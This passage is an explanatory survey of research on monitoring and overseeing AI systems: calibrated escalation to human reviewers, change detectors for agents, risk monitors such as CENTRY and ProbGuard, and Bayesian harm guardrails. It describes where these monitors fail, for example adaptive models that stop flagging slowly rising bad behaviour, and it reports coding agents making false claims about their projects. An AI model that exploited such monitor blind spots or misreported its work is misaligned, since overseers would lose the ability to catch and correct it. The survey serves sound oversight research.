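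The threshold changes during the task, and at each moment it equals the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of ever crossing the threshold. This limits false alarms, whereas KnowNo's threshold limits errors. If 50 of 100 runs succeed, a 10% limit means the detector should raise at most five false alarms on average. The limit doesn't determine how many of the 50 failures the detector catches, which depends on how well the score separates failures from successes. On new tasks in simulation, the better of two versions scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best existing method.

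An alarm is also less useful if it comes late. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses an accuracy measure that gives less credit for late detection. Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a useless detector that flags every run immediately would get the best score.

### A judge with a fixed threshold

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers people would prefer, because there are too many pairs for people to read. But even strong models overestimate how often people will agree with them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the judge answer only when its confidence is above a threshold set from 500 human-labeled cases.

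They start from a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count the accepted cases where the judge disagreed with people, then calculate the highest plausible true rate of disagreement. They stop before this rate exceeds the limit. Suppose the judge accepts 200 cases and disagrees with people on 16. The observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 11%, so this threshold fails a 10% limit. With 12 disagreements, the plausible maximum is just under 9%, so the threshold passes.

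The resulting guarantee is

P(judge disagrees with people | judge answers) ≤ α,

where α is the limit, and it holds for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. It covers only the cases that the judge decides itself, so correct answers from people cannot hide the judge's errors, as they can with KnowNo.

Jung and colleagues also save money by starting with a cheap model and escalating doubtful cases to stronger ones. If even the strongest model is unsure, the system abstains. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, the models answered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's answers whenever it stated at least 90% confidence covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits. The guarantee therefore leaves about 44% of cases unanswered, which people would have to judge. The models don't learn from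 those judgments, so they will be just as unsure about similar cases in the future.

### Careful Judge

In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a system for yes-or-no decisions that learns from every case a person reviews. They split the expected squared difference between the AI system's stated probability and the reviewer's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) into four sources of error, and designed the system around them.

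Suppose reviewers would call 60% of comments of a certain kind hateful, and the AI system gives each a 0.9 probability of being called hateful. The expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. Even the best possible forecast, 0.6, would have an error of 0.24, because reviewers' judgments of such comments vary. The remaining 0.09 comes from the AI system, and Zhang and colleagues divide it into three parts.

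| Source of error | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The answer varies among cases that look the same | Escalate the case to a person |
| Systematic bias | The AI system is wrong in the same way across many cases | Correct its probabilities |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Too few reviewed cases resemble this one | Update the correction as reviews come in |
| Excess risk | The corrected model is still imperfect because data are limited | Recalibrate the threshold |

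The system learns the correction with a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar cases have similar errors. If a driving system misjudges a pedestrian at one junction, a reviewer's answer also changes its probabilities for similar junctions. The correction gets weaker as cases become less similar to the reviewed ones.

Each correction changes the model, so the old threshold may no longer keep errors below the limit. The simplest remedy is to reserve some reviewed cases for calibration, but then the model cannot learn from them. Careful Judge instead divides the reviewed cases into groups and trains several versions of the model, each without one group. It tests each version on the group left out, so every reviewed case is used for both training and calibration.

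The system chose which cases to send for review, so the reviewed cases are also not a fair sample. The calibration therefore gives more weight to types of case that were less likely to be chosen. In the simplest version, a case with a 20% chance of review counts five times as much as one that was certain to be reviewed.

The last step compares the corrected confidence with a threshold, which is higher for cases where the versions of the model disagree. If the confidence is not above the threshold, a person decides.

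Zhang and colleagues proved that, at any given time, the probability that the final decision is wrong is at most the chosen limit. The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed source and that reviewers are always right. In the theory, a separate rule also selects cases for review so that the model can learn from them. In the experiments, the researchers used one rule for both purposes and approximated the weights, so the proof doesn't fully cover the system they tested.

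### Fewer reviews under the same limit

The group compared Careful Judge with a fixed threshold on four datasets, with a 5% error limit. The fixed threshold was based on Jung and colleagues' method but used conformal prediction instead of their step-by-step test. The review rates below include the labels used for calibration. The last column divides the errors by the share of cases that nobody reviewed.

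| Task | Cases | Reviewed, fixed threshold | Reviewed, Careful Judge | Errors, all cases | Errors, AI decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting near-collisions | 10,000 | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Detecting hate speech | 7,054 | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Spotting workplace hazards | 1,100 | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Approving robot instructions | 1,437 | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

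Careful Judge needed about half as many reviews or fewer. It met the limit on every task, but it was wrong on nearly one in ten of the robot instructions it decided alone. The limit applies to all cases, including the half that people reviewed. A designer who cares about the unreviewed decisions would need a guarantee like the one Jung and colleagues give.

Careful Judge needed fewer reviews partly because it used more of the permitted errors. On near-collisions, the fixed threshold led to only 3.2% errors, well below the limit. But Careful Judge still did better after accounting for this difference. With a looser limit of 7.5% and fewer cases reserved for calibration, the fixed threshold led to 5.7% errors and still needed reviews for 35.4% of cases.

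The saving also depends on the quality of the AI system's confidence scores. In the hazard test, the AI model gave its confidence by answering a follow-up question. When the researchers calculated confidence from the original answer instead, the fixed threshold required review of 35.1% of cases and Careful Judge required review of 24.8%, so the saving fell from 62% to 29%.

Fixed thresholds can also perform unevenly. Zhang and colleagues divided the driving scenes into six groups, and the fixed threshold had an error rate above 5% in two of them, both with no collision in sight. Careful Judge's error rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.5% in all six. This is encouraging, but the proof covers only the overall error rate, and the smallest group had just 53 scenes.

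These tests used existing labels in place of answers from human reviewers. For near-collisions, the labels came from a more detailed simulation. If real reviewers misjudged 10% of the near-collision cases they saw, the total error rate would rise from 4.4% to about 7%, not counting any errors the model would learn from their wrong answers.

### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

All these limits depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and the system gives no warning when they don't. Suppose the robot with the 0.15 cut-off moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar utensils, where the right option falls below 0.15 in 30% of cases instead of 10%. Its success rate drops to 70% at best. If the model is confident in its wrong answers, the robot may ask fewer questions.

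The failure detectors already have this problem. Developers calibrate them on familiar tasks and use them on new ones, but the false alarm limit strictly holds only for tasks like those in the calibration set. This applies to both *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026), a more recent detector that aims to identify when a failure begins.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the *SAFE* detector with added clutter, new objects, different lighting and new robot tasks. To help the detector cope with these changes, they included altered scenes and reworded instructions in training and calibration. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of failures caught. For one robot model on a real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed.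 For a second model, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

The remedy for the first model took 62 extra runs on the robot, and it covers only the kinds of change the researchers thought to include. They say it doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

An error limit can also hold by luck when conditions change. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner on grids with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It still produced correct plans for 98.1% of missions, above the 95% target. However, the new missions were probably easier, because the grids were smaller and even the planner without the special training needed less help. Nothing in the method would have kept the planner on target if the missions had been harder.

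Careful Judge adapts as it works, but its proof covers only changes that the system causes by learning and by choosing which cases to review. The proof assumes that incoming cases come from one fixed source. In the near-collision test, the researchers drew scenes in random order from a single collection, so the test did not include a change such as a new city. Careful Judge could learn about a new kind of case if its confidence were low enough to trigger reviews. If it were confident but wrong, it would not request a review and would get no label to correct the error, the same gap that Lykouris and Weng described in content moderation.

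Adapting also takes a steady supply of labels. KnowNo and the fixed-threshold judge need 400 to 500 labels up front, not counting the cases they later escalate. Careful Judge used about 2,660 in the near-collision test, where it sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenes for review and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Most of these labels come from the reviews that keep errors below the limit, so they add little work if those reviews are needed anyway. Random checks on confident decisions would add more work.

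### Checking an error rate with fewer human labels

Random checks can show whether the error rate has risen, and an AI judge can reduce the number people have to do. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out how to combine the two at the lowest cost. Their method, SCALE, tests which of two rates is true for a whole population, such as whether 2% or 5% of a system's decisions are wrong. It does not decide whether any particular output is right.

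SCALE extends a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each check, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at a 5% error rate by their probability at a 2% rate, and stops once this ratio is high or low enough. Each wrong decision that a person finds multiplies the ratio by 2.5 (0.05/0.02), and each correct one multiplies it by 0.97 (0.95/0.98). If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion either way, people would have to check roughly 160 to 220 decisions on average.

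Suppose an AI judge flags 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones. It would flag 13.5% of all decisions if the error rate were 5%, and 11.4% if it were 2%. A flag therefore multiplies the ratio by only 1.18, so it is weak evidence, though inexpensive. If a person then confirms the error, the ratio rises by a further factor of 2.1. SCALE weighs the value of such evidence against its cost. For each item, it can use the AI judge alone, send the item straight to a person, or have a person check the judge's answer.

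In simulations by Ham and colleagues, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper. The saving was largest when human checks were moderately expensive, and small when they were very cheap or very expensive.

The basic version assumes the tester knows how often the AI judge flags wrong and correct decisions. If the judge's false alarm rate were 13% instead of the assumed 10%, it would flag 14.3% of decisions even at an error rate of 2%. That is more than the tester would expect at an error rate of 5%, so a tester who relied on the judge alone would probably reach the wrong conclusion. When the judge's accuracy is unknown, Ham and colleagues first have both the judge and people label a pilot sample, then add safety margins for the uncertainty in the estimates. The pilot adds human work, and a tester would have to repeat it if the judge's accuracy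 changed.

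## Monitoring a deployed AI agent by how surprising its behaviour is

SCALE assumes that a system's error rate stays constant during the test. But an AI agent, which takes many actions in a row to complete a task, may work well for an hour and then go wrong. One mistake can also lead to another. For example, a coding agent may misread an error message, edit the wrong file and base its next step on the result. A monitor for an agent therefore has to score actions in sequence and detect when the pattern changes.

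### Adding up small surprises

Suppose 5% of a coding agent's actions are odd when it is working normally, and 20% are odd when it has lost track of the task. An odd action might be opening a file unrelated to the task. Based on the 5% rate, an odd action has a surprise of 4.3 bits. A monitor that flagged every odd action would raise a false alarm on about one in 20 actions while the agent was working normally.

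The cumulative sum, a method that goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, collects evidence over many actions instead. Like Wald's test, it compares the probability of each action under two explanations:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + log₂ [P(action | faulty) / P(action | normal)]).

Here an odd action adds log₂(0.20/0.05), or 2 bits, and an ordinary action subtracts about 0.25 bits. The score never drops below zero, so a long period of normal work cannot offset a later fault. With a threshold of 5 bits, one odd action does not raise an alarm, but three within seven steps do.

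One very odd action may therefore matter less than several mildly odd ones. If an action occurs once in 1,000 steps whether or not the agent is faulty, it has a surprise of 10 bits but adds nothing to the score.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which covers detecting when a language model starts making things up, uses two standard measures of a detector's performance. The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of normal steps before the detector raises an alarm. The expected detection delay is the mean number of steps between the start of a fault and the alarm. In the coding example, these are about 500 and 22 actions, compared with 20 and 5 for a monitor that flags every odd action. Raising the threshold by one bit roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about five actions to the delay. Raising it makes sense if a fault only wastes time, but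 not if the agent could delete a database in three actions.

The share of normal tasks that a monitor interrupts depends on task length as well as the average run length. If each task takes 50 actions and the score restarts at zero with each task, an average run length of 500 actions means a false alarm in roughly one normal task in ten. *E-valuator* (2025) limits this share directly, as the *SAFE* detector does for robots. After each step, *E-valuator* runs a test on the scores that a separate verifier has given the agent so far.

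Designers rarely know how often a faulty agent would take each action, so they often cannot calculate the ratio in the cumulative sum. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. It predicts a numerical description of the agent's next step, treats the prediction error as surprise, and raises an alarm when the accumulated surprise exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within a set limit. Such a monitor might catch a fault that nobody anticipated, but it cannot distinguish a faulty action from a harmless rare one. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors for unfamiliar images.

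### CENTRY's medical example

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that also infers a likely cause for the behaviour it sees. It treats the agent as a black box and observes only each interaction y, which consists of what the agent received and what it did. Before each interaction, the monitor computes a probability for every possible outcome. Afterwards it calculates the surprise,

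Sₜ = −ln P(yₜ | earlier interactions and interventions),

in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm (1 nat is 1.44 bits). It then estimates a hidden state with four parts. One part changes quickly and follows the current interaction. The other three change slowly and represent risks from the agent's data, hardware and model. The monitor turns each slow part into a risk rating between 0 and 1, and intervenes if a rating exceeds its limit. Finally, it updates its own model with the new interaction and makes the next prediction.

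In this design, high surprise only marks an interaction for further investigation and does not trigger an intervention. Banerjee and Raju note that unexpected behaviour may be harmless, and that an agent may also cause harm while behaving as expected. The monitor calculates the risk ratings at every step, whether or not the interaction was surprising.

In one example, an assistant looks up medical information for clinicians. During a period of accepted use, its answers to questions about combining medicines usually included a source, some expression of uncertainty or advice to have someone review the case. The monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to answers with at least one of these features and 0.04 to confident answers with none. A clinician then asks about combining two medicines, and the assistant replies, "No special review or monitoring is needed." The surprise of this answer is −ln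 0.04, or 3.22 nats. This is above the threshold of 2.50 nats (a probability of about 0.082), so the monitor flags the answer.

The monitor then estimates the three slow states. Each estimate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the rating is the probability that the state is above zero.

| Possible source of risk | Mean of estimate | Risk rating | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.50 | 0.977 | 0.3 |
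| Hardware | −0.57 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Model | −0.45 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

Only the data rating exceeds its limit. Because it is also above 0.90, the monitor applies the strictest of three options. It disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The assistant keeps working, but the intervention affects only later answers, and the clinician has already received the first one.

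The monitor predicts that the data rating will fall to 0.02. But if the clinician asks the same question again, the predicted probability of a confident answer without a source is 0.039, almost the same as the original 0.04. Banerjee and Raju do not give the probability without the intervention, so the example does not show how much the intervention would change it.

These numbers only illustrate the calculation, and CENTRY has not been tested on a working system. Inferring the cause would probably be the hardest step in practice. The monitor has to learn to do this from a database of past behaviour whose causes people have established, for instance by disabling a source and checking whether similar answers became rarer. One of the paper's theorems gives a number of observations that is enough to tell two possible causes apart. For example, 40 are enough for 95% confidence if a fault shifts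 the observations by as much as their normal noise. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that each cause leaves a distinct trace. But successive answers in one conversation are rarely independent, and a bad source and a bad model could produce the same confident answer.

### What the theorems on alarms assume

CENTRY's theorems on false alarms and detection delay concern the risk ratings, not the surprise score. The false-alarm theorem assumes that behaviour is stable and that the monitor's estimate varies around its usual level in a bell curve, with each value depending partly on the last. If the alarm level is d standard deviations above the usual level, the share of steps with a false alarm is at most

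½ e^(−d²/2).

For d = 3, this is about 6 steps in 1,000.

The theorem on delay assumes that a hidden risk jumps to a new level and stays there. Let Δ be the distance from the current estimate to the new level, γ the distance by which the new level exceeds the alarm level, a the fraction of the state that carries over from one step to the next, and σ the noise in the estimate. The expected delay is then at most

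Δ / [(1 − a)γ − 0.80σ].

With Δ = 2, γ = 1, a = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the limit is about 17 steps, although without noise the estimate would cross the alarm level after four steps. If σ were 0.26, the denominator would be negative and the theorem would give no limit.

The theorem also assumes that the monitor has the correct new dynamics from the moment of the jump. This is a very strong assumption, because a monitor is supposed to detect a fault without being given this information. The theorem therefore puts an upper limit on how long a monitor with the correct dynamics takes to raise its rating, but a monitor without them may take much longer.

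For the surprise score, a separate result applies when the possible responses form a discrete set. The long-run share of flagged interactions is then at most B divided by the threshold, where B is an upper bound on the average surprise. In the medical example, an accurate model would have an average surprise of 0.168 nats, so at most 6.7% of interactions would be flagged. The actual share would be 4%, which is how often the assistant gives confident answers without a source in normal use. If 1,000 clinicians a day asked such questions, reviewers would get about 40 flags a day even with nothing wrong.

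### Predicting unsafe states from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first released as Pro2Guard) tests a monitor that learns how an agent usually behaves and estimates whether it will reach an unsafe state. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the monitor counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in kitchen", or about 17%.

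These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it has an 80% chance of returning, a 10% chance of reaching the ten-minute limit and a 10% chance of neither. The chance that it reaches the limit before it returns is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. Its chance of staying safe is therefore at most 89%, so a monitor that requires 90% intervenes. Leaving the kitchen may be ordinary behaviour, so a surprise score might not flag it.

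Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tried the method on the Apollo driving system in simulation, with 30 recorded runs for each of seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or collision.

| Required chance of staying safe | Violations predicted | False alarms on safe runs | Longest average warning | Scenarios with under 1 second's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 of 7 | 0% | 15.8 s | 3 |
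| 50% | 7 of 7 | 75% | 23.0 s | 2 |
| 70% | 7 of 7 | 100% | 38.7 s | 1 |

Only the 30% setting looks usable. At 70%, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run, so its perfect detection means little. But even at 30%, the shortest average warning was 0.01 seconds, and the monitor's calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so detecting an event in advance doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it. The safe runs also came from only six scenarios, so the actual false-alarm rate at 30% could be well above zero.

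The second test used a household agent that ran on the language model GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's instructions so that it could change its plan. The last column shows the loss in completed tasks divided by the reduction in unsafe runs.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
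|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test, but false alarms seem to have been common, because stopping the agent at the 90% setting reduced the number of tasks it completed by 82%. A warning at the same setting reduced that number by only 20%, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. The monitor could also send its alarms to a person, who might recognise the false ones and let the agent continue, but neither test included human reviewers.

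The chains are estimated from little data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 driving runs to estimate the chance of staying safe to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. For a somewhat stronger guarantee, they would need 530 to about 100,000 household runs. More runs would not help if the chosen facts left out something important. The chain treats an agent that has just made three mistakes the same as one that has made none if both are in the same state.

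### Taking over and handing back

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether those earlier mistakes matter. In 163 recorded sessions of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, they found 161 incidents. Each was either an action error, which is an attempt to do something that cannot work, or a state error, which is a false claim about the project. In one session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong location after 5.3 minutes. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step.

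They predicted incidents with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

rate at time t = background rate + sum of the remaining effects of earlier incidents.

The effects fade over a few minutes. With a time scale of 3.2 minutes, for example, 39% of an incident's effect would remain by the second error in that session. The comparison model used the same background information, such as the project and the time since the session began, but not earlier incidents.

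On 78 sessions not used for fitting, which contained 52 incidents, the model with memory predicted the timing of incidents better than the one without, by 10.0 nats in total (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On average, it made the observed record about 1.2 times as probable per incident. Memory also improved predictions on 950 test runs of agents with conflicting goals. Earlier incidents therefore help to predict later ones, but only modestly. This does not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult task could cause both. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The labels are provisional, and the researchers had tried other versions of the model before settling on this one.

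They then developed a rule for switching control between a person and the agent, but tested it only in simulation. The rule sets the rate of switching, not the exact moment. At a rate of two switches an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes and the chance of a switch within ten minutes is 28%. If incidents occur while the agent works alone, the rate at which the person takes over rises. When the person is in control and no incidents occur, the memory of earlier ones fades, the person checks less and the rate of handing control back to the agent rises. Because a switch may take some time, a critical incident would need an immediate override instead.

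Yan and colleagues trained the rule by trial and error to balance project quality against risk, supervision and switching. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Score, starting with the agent | Score, starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned rule without it | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

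Without the memory, the learned rule did worse than leaving the person in control throughout. How long the person stays in control depends heavily on the assumed costs. In simulations that started with the agent in control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value cut the share of time the person was in control from 76% to 14%, and the average number of incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2.

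The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident as soon as it happens and that checking makes further incidents less likely. In the GitHub sessions, the researchers identified the errors afterwards, sometimes using evidence that was not available at the time. A supervisor who noticed an error ten minutes late would have missed most of the period of raised risk.

Handing back control after a quiet period is also risky because the agent's errors may have come from a false statement still in its notes. A person might work for an hour without incident and leave that statement uncorrected. The supervisor could instead have the agent propose actions during this hour without carrying them out, and return control once enough of its proposals have been right. That would take more of the supervisor's time, but it would provide evidence about the agent.

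### When the expectation adapts to bad behaviour

A monitor that learns from each new interaction can adapt to a fault and stop detecting it. Suppose the medical assistant's share of confident answers without a source rises gradually from 4% to 9%, and the expectation model is updated to match. The surprise of such an answer falls from 3.22 to 2.41 nats, below the threshold of 2.50, so the monitor stops flagging these answers even though they have become more than twice as common.

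CENTRY has only partial protection against this. A new interaction enters the database of known causes only after people have found evidence for its cause, which keeps the monitor's own guesses out of the database. But the monitor still updates its predictions with every interaction, including the bad ones, so bad answers can become less surprising. Their risk ratings could still stay high if the monitor has learned to associate such answers with bad data.

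Banerjee and Raju also prove that, under certain conditions, the influence of the monitor's initial beliefs shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, less than 1% of that influence remains after 500 steps. This helps if the initial beliefs were wrong, but a correct initial judgement of what is acceptable also fades.

A fixed reference model can reveal slow drift. Suppose a second monitor keeps the original 4% as its normal rate and uses a cumulative sum to look for a rise to 9%, with a threshold of 5 nats. It would detect the rise after about 180 answers on average and raise a false alarm about once in 10,000 answers. The designers would have to compare each new version of the expectation model with this reference, not just with the previous version, because each update may look harmless on its own.

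However, a fixed reference also flags legitimate changes, as the hospital models did after a new guideline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that after a detected change, developers may need to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. A person first has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable, because refitting the model to recent data without this review would make the drift the new standard.

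### When good solutions are unexpected

A more capable agent can look like a faulty one. Suppose developers upgrade the coding agent from the first example, and it starts to solve problems in ways the old version rarely used. The share of odd actions rises from 5% to 20%, just as it would if the agent had lost track of its task. The cumulative sum raises an alarm after about 22 actions in both cases, because it detects a change in behaviour whether or not the behaviour has become worse.

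Refitting the expectation model to the new version reduces these alarms, but someone must first check that the new runs are good. Some alarms will remain, because an agent that can find original solutions will keep producing ones that aren't in its records. If reviewers reject solutions because they are unfamiliar, monitoring also removes part of the benefit of using a more capable agent.

Designers can avoid some of these false alarms by predicting less detail. CENTRY's example scores only whether an answer is cautious, so a new and better explanation causes no surprise if it cites a source. *ProbGuard* tracks only the facts that experts consider relevant to safety, so an agent that invents a new way to cook dinner raises no alarm as long as it does not leave the stove unattended. But a monitor that ignores detail misses any danger outside its categories. The household monitor would not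 react if the agent put a metal bowl in the microwave, unless someone had included that fact.

A clear test of success can help reviewers assess unusual behaviour. If an unusual program passes its tests, a reviewer has less reason to stop it, although the tests may not cover everything the program does. Medical advice has no such immediate test, so a reviewer has to judge the content of an unexpected answer. That takes longer than noticing that the answer is unusual, and may require more medical knowledge than the agent has.

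## Blocking or deferring actions when plausible world models predict harm

*ProbGuard*'s warnings depend on the accuracy of a single Markov chain. Designers who do not know which model of the world is true can instead keep several and block an action if any plausible one predicts harm. Unlike a surprise score, this check evaluates an action's predicted consequences before the agent acts.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published in the proceedings of the 2025 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) studies how cautious such a check needs to be. The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members have different theories that all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one, and the others may outvote that member. If the committee acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member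 gives, it cannot underestimate the true risk. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the check also has to take their plausibility into account.

### The cautious theory

In this work, a theory is a complete probability model of what the system observes, together with a probability of harm for each action. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to the data.

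| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.063. If the limit is 0.1, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. The cautious rule uses the product only to select a theory. It selects B, which has the largest product, and blocks the action because B's own probability of harm, 0.5, is above the limit. If the rule compared B's product, 0.045, with the limit instead, it would allow the action.

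Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are all different and can be listed one by one, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior then approaches 1. Once that posterior is the largest, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only by predicting a higher probability of harm.

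The theorem does not establish how much data is enough. In the example, the estimate of 0.5 is high enough if A or B is true, but too low if C is true, because the real risk is then 0.9. The guardrail would still block the action at a limit of 0.1 but would allow it at a limit of 0.6.

### When the data are not independent

An agent that learns while it acts affects what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues used a weaker result, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because the inverse of that posterior is never expected to rise, whatever the agent has observed so far, so the chance that it ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty. If the true theory has a prior of 1/3, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that its posterior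 never falls below 1/60, or about 0.017.

It follows that the probability of harm is at most the largest product divided by both δ and the prior of the true theory. With the same numbers, this bound is 0.045 × 60, or 2.7, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The stronger version sorts the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posteriors. It retains every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total so far, then takes the highest probability of harm among those it has kept:

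P(harm | true theory) ≤ the maximum of P(harm | theory) over the retained theories.

If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, this holds for all actions at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, B's posterior is 9.1% of the running total (0.09/0.99) and C's is 1%. If the three theories had equal priors of 1/3, setting α just under 1.7% would give 95% assurance. The rule would then keep A and B but drop C, and the bound would be 0.5. For 98% assurance, α must be below 0.67%, so the rule would also keep C and the bound would rise to 0.9.

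The robot planner KnowNo needed new cases to resemble its calibration cases. This bound has no such requirement, but to choose α the designer must know a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a game called the exploding bandit. An agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to an arm's average reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and learns from the rewards it receives. A reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns.

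The experiment compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail based on the average and with one given the true probability of harm, over 10,000 games. With α near 1, the rule that uses α rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. In between, it performed much like the guardrail based on the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The product rule was about as conservative as the other rule with a low α, although the game broke the product rule's assumption of independent data.

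The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a moderate α to the simpler average. The theorem does not help much with the choice either, because each list has a prior of about 0.001, so 95% assurance requires an α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing for an α above 0.001. At large values of α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

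Even the guardrail that used the true world model allowed many explosions when the limit on each action's risk was 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 93%. To keep the risk for the whole game at 5%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.2%.

None of these guardrails refers decisions to a person. The agent chooses among the unblocked actions, and the game ends if there are none. A designer could escalate blocked actions to an operator, but the theorems do not cover the operator's mistakes or the harm caused by waiting. Other researchers have built agents that ask for help themselves.

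### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that also keeps a posterior over world models. The agent takes just enough of the most probable models to cover more than a fraction β of the posterior, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. Suppose the action in the example earns 1 if harmless and 0 if harmful. With β = 0.95, the agent considers A and B, and the action's worst-case reward is 0.5. The agent would therefore prefer a safe alternative that earns 0.6 under every model.

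Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.6 and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the mentor acts with 15% probability. The agent also lets the mentor act whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

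The mentor chooses the action without having to judge the agent's proposal, which helps when a plan is hard to understand. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to take by accident.

They proved that, if the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models the agent considers, then with probability 1 the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of a request approaches zero. These results do not limit the number of requests in any finite period. For example, 1/t and 1/√t both approach zero, but the agent would make about 10 requests in 10,000 steps if the probability at step t were 1/t, and about 200 if it were 1/√t.

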